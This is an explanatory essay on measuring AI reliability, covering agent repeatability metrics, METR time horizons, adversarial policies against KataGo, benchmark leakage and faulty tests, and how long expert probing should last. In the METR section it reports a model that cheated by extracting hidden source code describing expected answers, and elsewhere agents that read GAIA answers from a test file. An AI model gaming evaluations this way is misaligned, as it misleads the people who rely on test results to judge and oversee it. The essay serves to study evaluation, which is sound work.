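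Five runs of a task can reveal a very erratic system, but they are too few to show that a system is dependable, because one that succeeds 87 percent of the time will still pass all five about half the time.

### Long tasks

Repeatability matters more when a task has many steps. Suppose an assistant organises a conference in twenty steps, from booking a hall to paying the caterer, and gets each step right 95 percent of the time. If one mistake spoils the result, the chance that the conference goes to plan is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. To get the whole job right 95 percent of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.7 percent of the time.

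The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody fixes them. If mistakes cluster in a few runs, more runs will be free of them than calculated. Fixing mistakes also makes a large difference. An assistant that catches and fixes half its mistakes effectively gets 97.5 percent of steps right, and finishes all twenty correctly 60 percent of the time. People make plenty of small mistakes in long jobs but catch many before they do any harm, so comparing single steps could make a machine look closer to human performance than it is.

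### How repeatable are AI agents?

Rabanser and colleagues measured repeatability and robustness in AI agents, which can take actions such as browsing the web or changing a booking, as well as answer questions. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, so GPT-6 Astra is not among them. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve searching the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customers who contact an airline. It had 50 airline tasks, but 24 contained errors, so they used the remaining 26.

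Each agent attempted every task five times. Models can give different answers to the same question because they normally choose their words partly at random. Rabanser and colleagues turned this randomness off where they could. Some variation remained because small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change what a model writes.

Their score for repeatability, "outcome consistency", is

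(2*p̂* − 1)²

for each task, where *p̂* is the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over all tasks. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1 on that task. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. But five failures also give 1, because the agent did the same thing every time.

This keeps repeatability separate from accuracy, but makes the score easy to misread. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages results over the two benchmarks, the least accurate agent completes 17 percent of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80. Another completes 79 percent and scores 0.81. The first agent is consistent mainly because it fails most tasks. Someone deciding whether a system is AGI would learn more from pass^k, which gives no credit for failing consistently.

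To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its ordinary accuracy, capping the result at 1. An agent that falls from 80 percent to 72 percent when someone rewords the instructions would score 0.9. They also tested agents by making tools fail and changing the format of data, such as the way a booking system writes dates.

They found that accuracy rose steadily over two years of releases, while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent from run to run as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task and don't always use the same one.

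The τ-bench results for two OpenAI models, from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, show how uneven the progress was:

| Measure | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to tool failures | 1.00 | 1.00 |
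| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Accuracy rose by 19 points, but outcome consistency hardly changed. An agent would score 0.83 for outcome consistency if it gave the same result every time on about three-quarters of the tasks and had one result in five that differed on the rest. Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 was less consistent on GAIA's more open-ended tasks, scoring 0.61 against 0.84 on τ-bench. Those two scores also reflect how much the agent's methods and costs vary.

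Part of the lag comes from how the researchers built the overall score. Most agents already coped almost perfectly with tool failures, so that component had little room to rise. Another component rewards an agent for taking similar steps each time, which is useful to an auditor but has little to do with general intelligence, since a person who solves the same problem in two ways is no less intelligent. Outcome consistency can also fall as a model improves, because a model that used to fail a task every time may start to succeed on some attempts. The overall score is therefore weak evidence that newer models are hardly more dependable than older ones. The substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k in all 15 models is a stronger finding because it doesn't depend on the components' weights.

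The early results also needed correcting. In Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper*, outcome consistency ranged from 30 to 75 percent, but the original formula gave zero to every task on which any of the five results differed. With the corrected formula, the averages on the tracker range from 55 to 87 percent. The team also found that agents could sometimes get GAIA's answers from a file on the test computer or from public websites, and blocked both sources.

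### Changing the question

A system can succeed every time at one version of a question and still fail when somebody rewords it. The best-known experiment on this is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They turned word problems from a popular test of school mathematics into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. The models of the time scored lower when only the numbers changed. Their scores fell much further, by up to 65 percent, when the researchers added a clause that looked relevant but had no effect on the answer, such as a remark that some of the kiwis in a counting problem were smaller than average.

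Those models are two years old, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. Rabanser and colleagues ran a more recent experiment, but they reworded the instructions and did not change the numbers. They had GPT-4o write five new versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. Most of the leading models lost very little accuracy on τ-bench, and GPT-5.5 lost none, but several models did much worse on GAIA.

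Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench limits the harm from agents' misreadings. An airline agent can take only a few actions, so it will often choose the right one even if it slightly misunderstands the request. An agent that misreads a GAIA question may search for the wrong thing and base the rest of its work on what it finds. If they are right, a high robustness score on a narrow task is not good evidence of robustness on open-ended work.

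It is also hard to reword a question without changing its difficulty. One of the paper's sample questions asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A supposedly equivalent version names both France and Paris, so the system can skip two of the steps. Other rewordings could remove a detail that the system needs. Testers should therefore give the new versions to people as well, because if their accuracy also dropped, that would suggest a fault in the question.

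Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, explain why wording causes trouble for almost every benchmark. In the simplest theory of testing, a person's result on a question is their true ability plus random error, so the errors cancel out over many questions. Jo and Wilson add a term for the effect of wording:

result = ability + effect of wording + random error

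A typical benchmark asks each question in only one way, so testers can't separate the first two terms. Repeating the same question doesn't help, because the wording has the same effect on every run. Testers would have to average the results over many natural wordings, and even then they would be assuming that the helpful and unhelpful wordings balance out.

### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent

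How capable a system looks can depend heavily on the success rate required. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the Berkeley research organisation METR, gives results at two rates. METR tests models on more than a hundred software tasks and measures each task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs for it. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, and its *80% time horizon* is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time.

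To build the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on two existing sets of tasks and 66 new, shorter tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the time the task takes people. The horizons are the task lengths at which this curve crosses 50 and 80 percent.

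Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. A manager could give it two days' work if failure half the time is tolerable, but only a morning's work if it needs to succeed four times out of five.

Stricter requirements would shorten the horizon much more. A curve of METR's type that passed through exactly 16 hours and 3 hours would reach 95 percent at about 27 minutes and 99 percent at about 4 minutes. The 95 and 99 percent figures are extrapolations, and a few badly designed short tasks could change them a lot. But they show why two people can agree on the data while one says that a model does days of work and the other says that it can't be trusted with an hour of it.

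The time horizon doesn't itself measure repeatability. If a model succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks, it might solve half of those tasks on every attempt, or all of them on half its attempts. METR's repeated runs could help distinguish these cases, but the time horizon would be the same in both.

METR's estimate is also very uncertain for the strongest models. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned readers to take this noise seriously. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so there were too few failures to show where its limit was. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound.

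Cheating also makes success rates uncertain. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited a fault in the test or broke the rules (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. An 80 percent success rate is a poor measure of reliability if some of the successes came from cheating.

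METR has since had to rely on other evidence as well. Its September 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 used five difficult tasks (METR, 2026), far too few to fit a reliable curve. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they were tracking were also getting harder to measure.

Success on these tasks may also overstate success at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined OpenAI's data on its own use of AI. He found that the length of real tasks its systems completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Lee suggests that such a gap could arise because benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while real ones often depend on other people and have goals that change. Naam's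 comparison isn't controlled, because employees choose which jobs to give an AI and may try harder ones as it improves. It is still a good reason not to assume that an AI with an 80% horizon of three hours will succeed at 80% of three-hour office tasks.

### Does one success prove the ability?

Someone who has once played a difficult sonata from memory can play it, even if they hit a wrong note the following week. By the same reasoning, a system that has once solved a problem has the ability to solve it, and later failures are lapses. This reasoning favours pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds.

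How convincing a single success is depends on the chance of succeeding without the ability. Jo and Wilson describe a family of models from educational testing in which a person with the necessary skills still gets a question wrong with some *slip* probability, and a person without them gets it right with some *guess* probability. If a multiple-choice question with four options has a slip probability of 10 percent and a guess probability of 25 percent, a correct answer is only 3.6 times as likely from someone who has the skills as from someone who lacks them. For a long proof of a new theorem, the guess probability is practically zero, so a single success is close to conclusive.

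A success is weaker evidence of ability if it took many attempts. If a system without the ability has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding by luck on each attempt, it has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Readers therefore need to know how many attempts a developer made to interpret the best result it publishes.

An ability may be hard to use if it appears only sometimes. In mathematics this can be a small problem, because software can check a formal proof. If a system finds a valid proof 60 percent of the time, it will almost certainly produce one within five attempts, and the software will identify it. Legal advice can't be checked this way, so a client who gets five conflicting answers may be worse off than one who gets none.

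The system could solve this problem itself if it could identify which of its answers were right. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by asking agents how confident they were after each task. They paired every success with every failure and measured the share of pairs in which the agent had reported more confidence in the success. Guessing would give 0.5. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 scored 0.57 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72, so the newer model's confidence gave some indication of whether it had succeeded but was often misleading. On GAIA, the ability to tell successes from failures had not noticeably improved across the models, and it had got worse in some of the newest. If a system like this succeeds in one of five attempts, it can't reliably pick out the correct one.

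The opposing argument is that an unreliable ability is not human-level. If a translator got three out of five contracts right but couldn't say which three, no employer would call her competent, however good those three were. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan likewise treat unreliability as a barrier to AGI, one of six that the UK's AI Security Institute has identified.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a system that is always right is also perfectly repeatable, but they point out that current systems are far from perfect. They are responding to the common argument that the problem will disappear as models get more capable. For unsupervised work where mistakes are costly, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think reliability would stop being a separate concern only at an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.999 percent. An agent that handles 100 requests a day would average one mistake a day at 99 percent accuracy,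 one every ten days at 99.9 percent, and about one every three years at 99.999 percent.

They acknowledge that they may be wrong about the pace of progress. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99 to 99.9 percent will be as hard as going from 90 to 99 percent.

Their threshold is sensible for a machine that runs a factory unattended, but strange as a requirement for general intelligence. Many competent people make more than one mistake in 1,000 tasks, which is why hospitals and banks use checklists and second signatures. A system could be too unreliable to run a factory unattended and still be as reliable as the people who work there.

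Which argument is stronger depends partly on the definition of AGI. If AGI means the ability to do most economically valuable work, as in OpenAI's charter, reliability is part of the definition, because an employer pays for finished work. If it means having the same range of abilities as people, occasional failures matter less, but how the system fails still matters. Jo and Wilson point out that theories of human testing treat mistakes as random, whereas the mistakes of AI systems shift systematically with wording, settings and context. A failure that depends on the wording is therefore different from an ordinary lapse, and may show that the ability was narrower than it seemed.

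Testers can distinguish these cases by repeating a question both word for word and in different wordings. Suppose a system succeeds 60 percent of the time overall. If it succeeds about 60 percent of the time with every wording, it has the ability but uses it erratically. If it always succeeds with six wordings out of ten and never with the other four, it is consistent but not robust, and it has probably learned something less general than the skill the testers meant to measure. Letting the first system try again and check its work could improve its results, but more attempts at the same wording would not help the second.

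### How repeatable are people?

These measures of reliability need a human baseline. Rabanser and colleagues compare their 15 models with one another and with a perfect score of 1, so their results don't show whether an outcome consistency of 0.83 is better or worse than a person's. METR uses experts to establish how long a task takes, but its horizons don't measure how often an expert would succeed if given the same task again. An 80% horizon of three hours would seem much less of a weakness if experts also failed one in five three-hour tasks.

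Human repeatability is hard to measure because people remember tasks they have done before. A programmer who fixed a bug on Monday will fix it faster on Tuesday, whereas a model without lasting memory starts fresh each time. Researchers can wait until people have forgotten, as they do when they show doctors the same scans again after several weeks. They can also write equally difficult versions of a task that look different. Giving one task to five people is easier, but it doesn't measure repeatability because it mixes one person's lapses with differences in skill between people.

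Customer service would be a good place to start. Airline staff deal with so many requests that they might not notice if five supposed customers brought them the same problem over a month, with different names and dates. Researchers could give an AI agent the same five versions, with the same policies to consult and the same opportunity to check its work, and compare how often the staff and the agent handle all five correctly (pass^5). If trained staff did so 70 percent of the time, an agent at 65 percent would be nearly as dependable. If they did so 98 percent of the time, the same agent would be far less dependable than the staff, even if it had handled every request correctly at least once.

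## Can a high score hide failures that experts would find?

The main argument for also having experts probe a system is that repeating and rewording every question in a benchmark reveals nothing about the questions that aren't in it. Critics reply that experts are unreliable testers and that their findings are often little more than anecdotes, and both sides have good evidence.

### What an average leaves out

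A travel assistant might plan journeys well except when a trip runs past midnight, when it always puts the arrival on the wrong day. If a benchmark of 1,000 typical journeys included five overnight trips, the assistant would score 99.5 percent, and its five errors would look like occasional slips. An expert who noticed one of them could ask for a night ferry, a sleeper train and a late flight, and would discover within minutes that the assistant gets every overnight trip wrong. The high score would be no use to a band that drives through the night between concerts, because the assistant would get those trips wrong.

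Rarer failures may not show up at all. If a system fails on one request in 1,000, a random sample of 500 requests has a 61 percent chance of containing no failures. A larger sample would be more likely to include one, but only for the kinds of request that somebody thought to collect.

Failures often cluster because they have a common cause. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) cites a well-known study of image classifiers that recognised cows far more readily on grass than on a beach, apparently because they had learned to rely on the background. If the test photographs come from the same kind of collection as the training photographs, nearly all the cows will be in fields, and the classifier will score well without having learned what a cow looks like.

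Better scoring can recover some of the lost information. Jo and Wilson describe item response theory, a method from educational testing for estimating ability from which questions a candidate gets wrong as well as how many. Two systems with the same accuracy can therefore receive different estimates. But the method can't detect failures on questions that weren't in the test.

### A superhuman Go program with an elementary weakness

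The game of Go provides a clear example of a hidden failure. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by completely surrounding it. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human professional.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the *adversary*, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. When planning a move, it could check how KataGo's neural network would respond, but it had no access to the network's internal settings.

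The first adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing before the result was settled, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

A new adversary, trained against the patched version, found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures all of it. A human player would avoid this mistake, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

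KataGo examines possible continuations before each move. When it examines 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best humans, but it lost 97 percent of 1,000 games to this adversary. At 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

The adversary loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. KataGo's results against normal opponents could not have revealed this weakness, because normal opponents don't play the way the adversary does.

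People can use the strategy too. One co-author, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The same player also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used similar attacks against several more leading Go programs.

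Experts hadn't found the flaw themselves. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness. They were trying to play well, so they were unlikely to try the bad moves that KataGo answered badly. It took a program searching for weaknesses to find one, but a human expert could then understand it, reproduce it and see how elementary the mistake was.

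### Why the repairs failed

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. He added more positions as online players found other versions of the attack. The retrained program defended well against the original adversary.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. In the second defence, an adversary and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program with a different type of neural network, a *vision transformer*, in case KataGo's type was bad at judging large groups of stones.

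| Defence | Attack | Positions the defender examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | A new trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
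| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | A variant of the ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences increased the computing needed for a successful attack, and the newly trained adversary in the table almost stopped winning when the defender examined more positions. But training that adversary still took less than 5 percent of the computing used to train its victim.

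Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, with changes to details such as its size or the stones inside it that make little difference to a human defender. The programs had learned to avoid the rings they had trained on without learning the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured. A person can usually learn that idea from a few examples.

### What carries over from Go

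The Go results show that a system with superhuman average ability can still make elementary mistakes. They are weaker evidence about how common such mistakes are in general systems. A Go player can steer the game towards a rare position, and losing one large group usually loses the game. Someone who asks for a translation normally isn't trying to cause a failure, and one bad sentence needn't ruin the rest. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

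Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than elsewhere, because an attacker has only a limited number of legal moves each turn, while someone attacking a chatbot can type anything. They also point out that Go programs are further ahead of humans than most systems are in their own fields. These arguments are compatible with the previous ones, because a conversation may offer more ways to cause a failure while each failure does less damage.

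The experiment also lacks a human baseline. The ring adversary needed more than 2,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Nobody can stop a Go professional from learning while they play her repeatedly to find a weakness, and after losing one ring of stones she would watch for the same attack in the next game. The contrast between KataGo and a human player is due as much to KataGo's inability to learn between games as to the weakness itself.

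A test that disqualified any system in which a specially trained adversary could find a flaw would therefore be very hard to pass. People might fail it too if anyone could run it on them. Tseng and colleagues offer a more useful standard, calling a Go program *human robust* if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human wouldn't. KataGo doesn't meet this standard. An equivalent for general systems would be a reasonable way to interpret Hassabis's phrase "obvious flaw".

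### Remembered answers and faulty questions

Leakage helped ruin SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source software. A model reads a report and the code, then writes a fix. The fix passes if it satisfies automatic tests that the model can't see.

OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 was used to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. GPT-5 had 15 turns per problem and could change its approach based on the replies. All three models remembered details of some problems or their official solutions. Given only a problem's reference number, Google's model reproduced details of the official fix, including line numbers. This was a kind of expert probing, with an AI model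 in place of the expert, and it revealed memorization that the models' scores could not.

A known test can lose its value even if no questions leak, because developers can choose training data that resembles the test and keep whichever version of a model scores best. Nguyen connects this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. He also describes the "benchmark lottery" hypothesis that small changes in the choice of tasks can substantially change how methods rank.

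The marking in SWE-bench Verified was also flawed. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems. The most common fault was a test that required some detail the bug report didn't mention. For example, one problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

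Leakage and faulty marking make each other worse. A model that has memorized the official fix can supply the unstated name, but a model that works out its own fix is unlikely to guess it. OpenAI first suspected leakage when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible.

The audit's figures imply that about 82 of the 500 problems were faulty, and the problems OpenAI didn't audit may include more. If no model could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, so any further gains would have been hard to interpret.

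OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, and others accepted incomplete fixes. The highest score on the 731 public tasks had reached 80.3 percent, or 587 passes. Even by the lower of OpenAI's two counts, 200 tasks were broken, leaving 531 sound ones, so at least 56 of those passes must have come from broken tasks.

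Faulty questions can also hide ability. FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems written and checked by expert mathematicians. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The June update in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), scores then rose across the board, while the rankings stayed broadly the same. Models had presumably been losing marks because of errors in the benchmark.

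FrontierMath had a better safeguard against leakage. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in the hardest tier, but Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the withheld ones. The model solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI couldn't see and 11 percent of those it could. Leakage would produce the opposite pattern. The sample is small, but other benchmarks could easily copy the method.

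### When the original researchers do the marking

Computers can check answers to coding and mathematics benchmarks, but they often can't check research, because part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had experts judge such work in "shadow evaluations". They gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. One of that paper's authors, who knew the question extremely well, then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

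They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built to handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments.

The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. Both reviewers still rejected the results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the data project, the agent tried a few signals that a detector might have used, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

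The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed fatal and trivial objections together, and the agents gave them similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed to start again with a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A benchmark that scored each step separately could have given the agents high scores without detecting the poor judgement that made both papers fail.

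The evidence is limited because the study covered only two papers. Each reviewer had already answered the question in their own way and knew that an AI had written the submission. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study. The agents had to submit a paper and had no option to report failure instead. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, they saw many of the same failures. They plan further tests with more papers and newer models.

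The study also has no human baseline, because it didn't give a human researcher the same question, six days and the same reviewer. The original authors had taken months, and a good doctoral student might also have produced a poor paper in a week. The reviews show that the agents' papers were bad, but not how far the agents fall short of a person working under the same conditions.

Even people who study AI agents professionally can't reliably predict the agents' weaknesses without testing them. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict what would happen. Ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't take. But of the eleven who answered a question about engineering, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

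### The case against probing

Experts often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If each committee had accepted 25 out of 100 papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 38, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

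Experts should agree more easily on an obvious flaw than on whether a conference should accept a paper, which is partly a matter of taste. The SWE-bench Pro audit gives this some support. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks that software had flagged, and "not broken" was never their most common verdict. They agreed less with OpenAI's AI-assisted review about what was wrong, with judgements overlapping in 74 percent of cases. However, the engineers knew that every task had been flagged, and they could consult the software's analysis after forming their own view.

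Experts also miss things. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, three experts independently checked every problem, and at least 82 faulty ones still got through. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a reader points out, apparently for the first time, that FrontierMath's first public sample problem was nonsense as stated. The problem's author agreed that it contained a nonsensical formula but thought that calling the whole problem nonsense was too strong. Competent people can therefore agree on an error and disagree about how much it matters, and a panel looking for obvious flaws in an AI system would probably do so often.

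Another objection is that probing favours memorable stories. Nguyen mentions AI systems that claim 9.11 is greater than 9.9. This example is easy to understand and retell, but it doesn't show how often systems make the mistake. An expert who reports three dreadful answers might have seen 30 good ones or 30,000. A panel can fix this by recording every question it asks, including those the system answers well.

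Critics also complain that the bar moves after each success. Nguyen observes that the meaning of "intelligence" has shifted as machines succeeded at tasks that used to be difficult. Some movement is reasonable, and Chollet's criterion depends on it. Moving the bar becomes unfair when judges count mistakes against the system that competent people also make. A panel could guard against this by writing down, before it starts, which people it will compare the system with and how often those people may fail.

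Testers may also mistake a good answer for a bad one, as Fridman suggested. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers might have preferred their own approach to the agents'. But automatic marking has the same weakness. The test that required "get_annotation" rejected correct fixes because they didn't look like the official one, and it would reject them every time. An expert can at least ask for an explanation.

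Nobody can repeat an expert's search exactly, which is a serious problem if the search finds nothing, because the search is then the only evidence. This matters much less if the experts find a flaw, because once others can reproduce it, how it was found doesn't matter. For example, Wang and colleagues published records of their games against KataGo, and KataGo's developer and many other people confirmed the weakness for themselves.

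### Turning failures into tests

People can also turn a reproducible failure into a test question. In 2021, Kiela and colleagues described Dynabench, a website for doing this. Visitors tried to write questions that a language model would get wrong, and other people checked that humans could answer them correctly. The successful questions could be used to test or train later models, and people then tried to fool the improved versions. Models then did much simpler jobs than current ones, such as deciding whether a review was positive, but the method doesn't depend on the job.

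If test designers keep only the questions that one model got wrong, that model will score zero on them, however well it does on ordinary questions. Another model with different weaknesses may score much higher without being more capable. Test designers can reduce this bias by collecting failures from several models.

Some collections of this kind remain difficult for years. Kirgis and colleagues noted in August 2026 that models still hadn't reached top marks on SimpleBench, a set of multiple-choice trick questions, although they had done so on much more technical benchmarks. They connected this with a well-known weakness of language models, which often don't question the premise of a request. Similarly, the agents in their study kept refining projects they should have abandoned.

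A collection of known failures can also become a test that developers train for. In the nine-round Go experiment, the final defender lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had trained against, so it would have scored nearly full marks on a test made up of them. Yet the next adversary in the series beat it in 42 percent of games. Testers therefore need to report how a system handles known failures separately from how easily a new search finds others.

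Machines and experts can share that search. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, software flagged 286 suspicious tasks and engineers judged 249 of them broken. In Go, a trained adversary found the ring attack and a human expert showed that a person could use it. Hassabis's panel could work similarly, with automated attackers finding failures and physicists and lawyers deciding which ones a competent colleague would never make. The panel could give the developer half of the examples of each failure and withhold the rest. If the next version handled only the examples its developer had seen, the panel would know the weakness was still there.

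## How long should experts have to search?

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Demis Hassabis suggested giving experts "a month or two" to find an obvious flaw. If they find none, the system may have no obvious flaws, or the search may have been too small to reveal them. But a short calculation based on the size of the search gives an upper limit on how common the flaws could be.

### The rule of three

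Suppose experts come across obvious flaws at a constant average rate of *λ* per expert-hour, meaning one hour of one expert's time. Divide a search of *T* expert-hours into *n* equal slices. The chance of finding a flaw in any one slice is about *λT*/*n*, so the chance of finding none in the whole search is

(1 − *λT*/*n*)^*n*

which approaches e^(−*λT*) as the slices get shorter. A system that reveals one flaw per 100 hours on average has a 37 percent chance of surviving a 100-hour search and a 5 percent chance of surviving a 300-hour one.

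To see what an empty search rules out, set the chance of survival to 5 percent and solve for the rate:

e^(−*λT*) = 0.05

*λ* = ln 20 / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*

If the true rate were higher than 3/*T*, the experts would have found something more than 95 percent of the time. A search that finds nothing therefore excludes such rates at 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this shortcut the *rule of three*.

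Doctors use this rule too. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when surgeons were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, from new keyhole operations. A surgeon who has lost none of 60 patients can rule out only death rates above 3/60, or 5 percent, and a 5 percent death rate would be very high for a routine operation.

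Hassabis's July version of the test might involve 300 experts for one month, and his May version a team of ten for two months, if each expert can spare 120 hours a month.

| | 300 experts, one month | 10 experts, two months |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-hours | 36,000 | 2,400 |
| Rates that an empty search excludes | More than one flaw per 12,000 hours | More than one flaw per 800 hours |
| Chance of missing one flaw per 800 hours | Practically zero | 5% |
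| Chance of missing one flaw per 12,000 hours | 5% | 82% |
| Chance of missing one flaw per 100,000 hours | 70% | 98% |

If an expert makes six probes an hour, the larger search contains 216,000 probes and excludes a failure rate above about 1.4 in 100,000. If a chatbot had 1.2 billion weekly users who each asked one question, that failure rate would give about 17,000 of them an obviously wrong answer every week. The smaller search would allow 250,000 wrong answers a week. Either panel's result could therefore be correct even if a newspaper reported a new obvious error every day for a year.

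The limit is also much weaker for any single subject. If the 300 experts cover 100 subjects, each subject gets three experts and 360 hours, which is only enough to rule out rates above one flaw per 120 hours. A system could be unable to read sheet music properly and still have a fair chance of passing tests by three musicians. The number of hours spent on each domain therefore matters to anyone who thinks an AGI must perform evenly across domains.

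The hours together support a limit of one failure per 12,000 hours for the whole system. Averaging the 100 separate limits would give one per 120 hours, which is too pessimistic. Each separate limit allows for bad luck in its own subject, and the experts are very unlikely to have had such bad luck in all 100. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that when the rule of three is used in medicine, combining several limits makes the result more pessimistic than the 5 percent level implies.

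### What the calculation assumes

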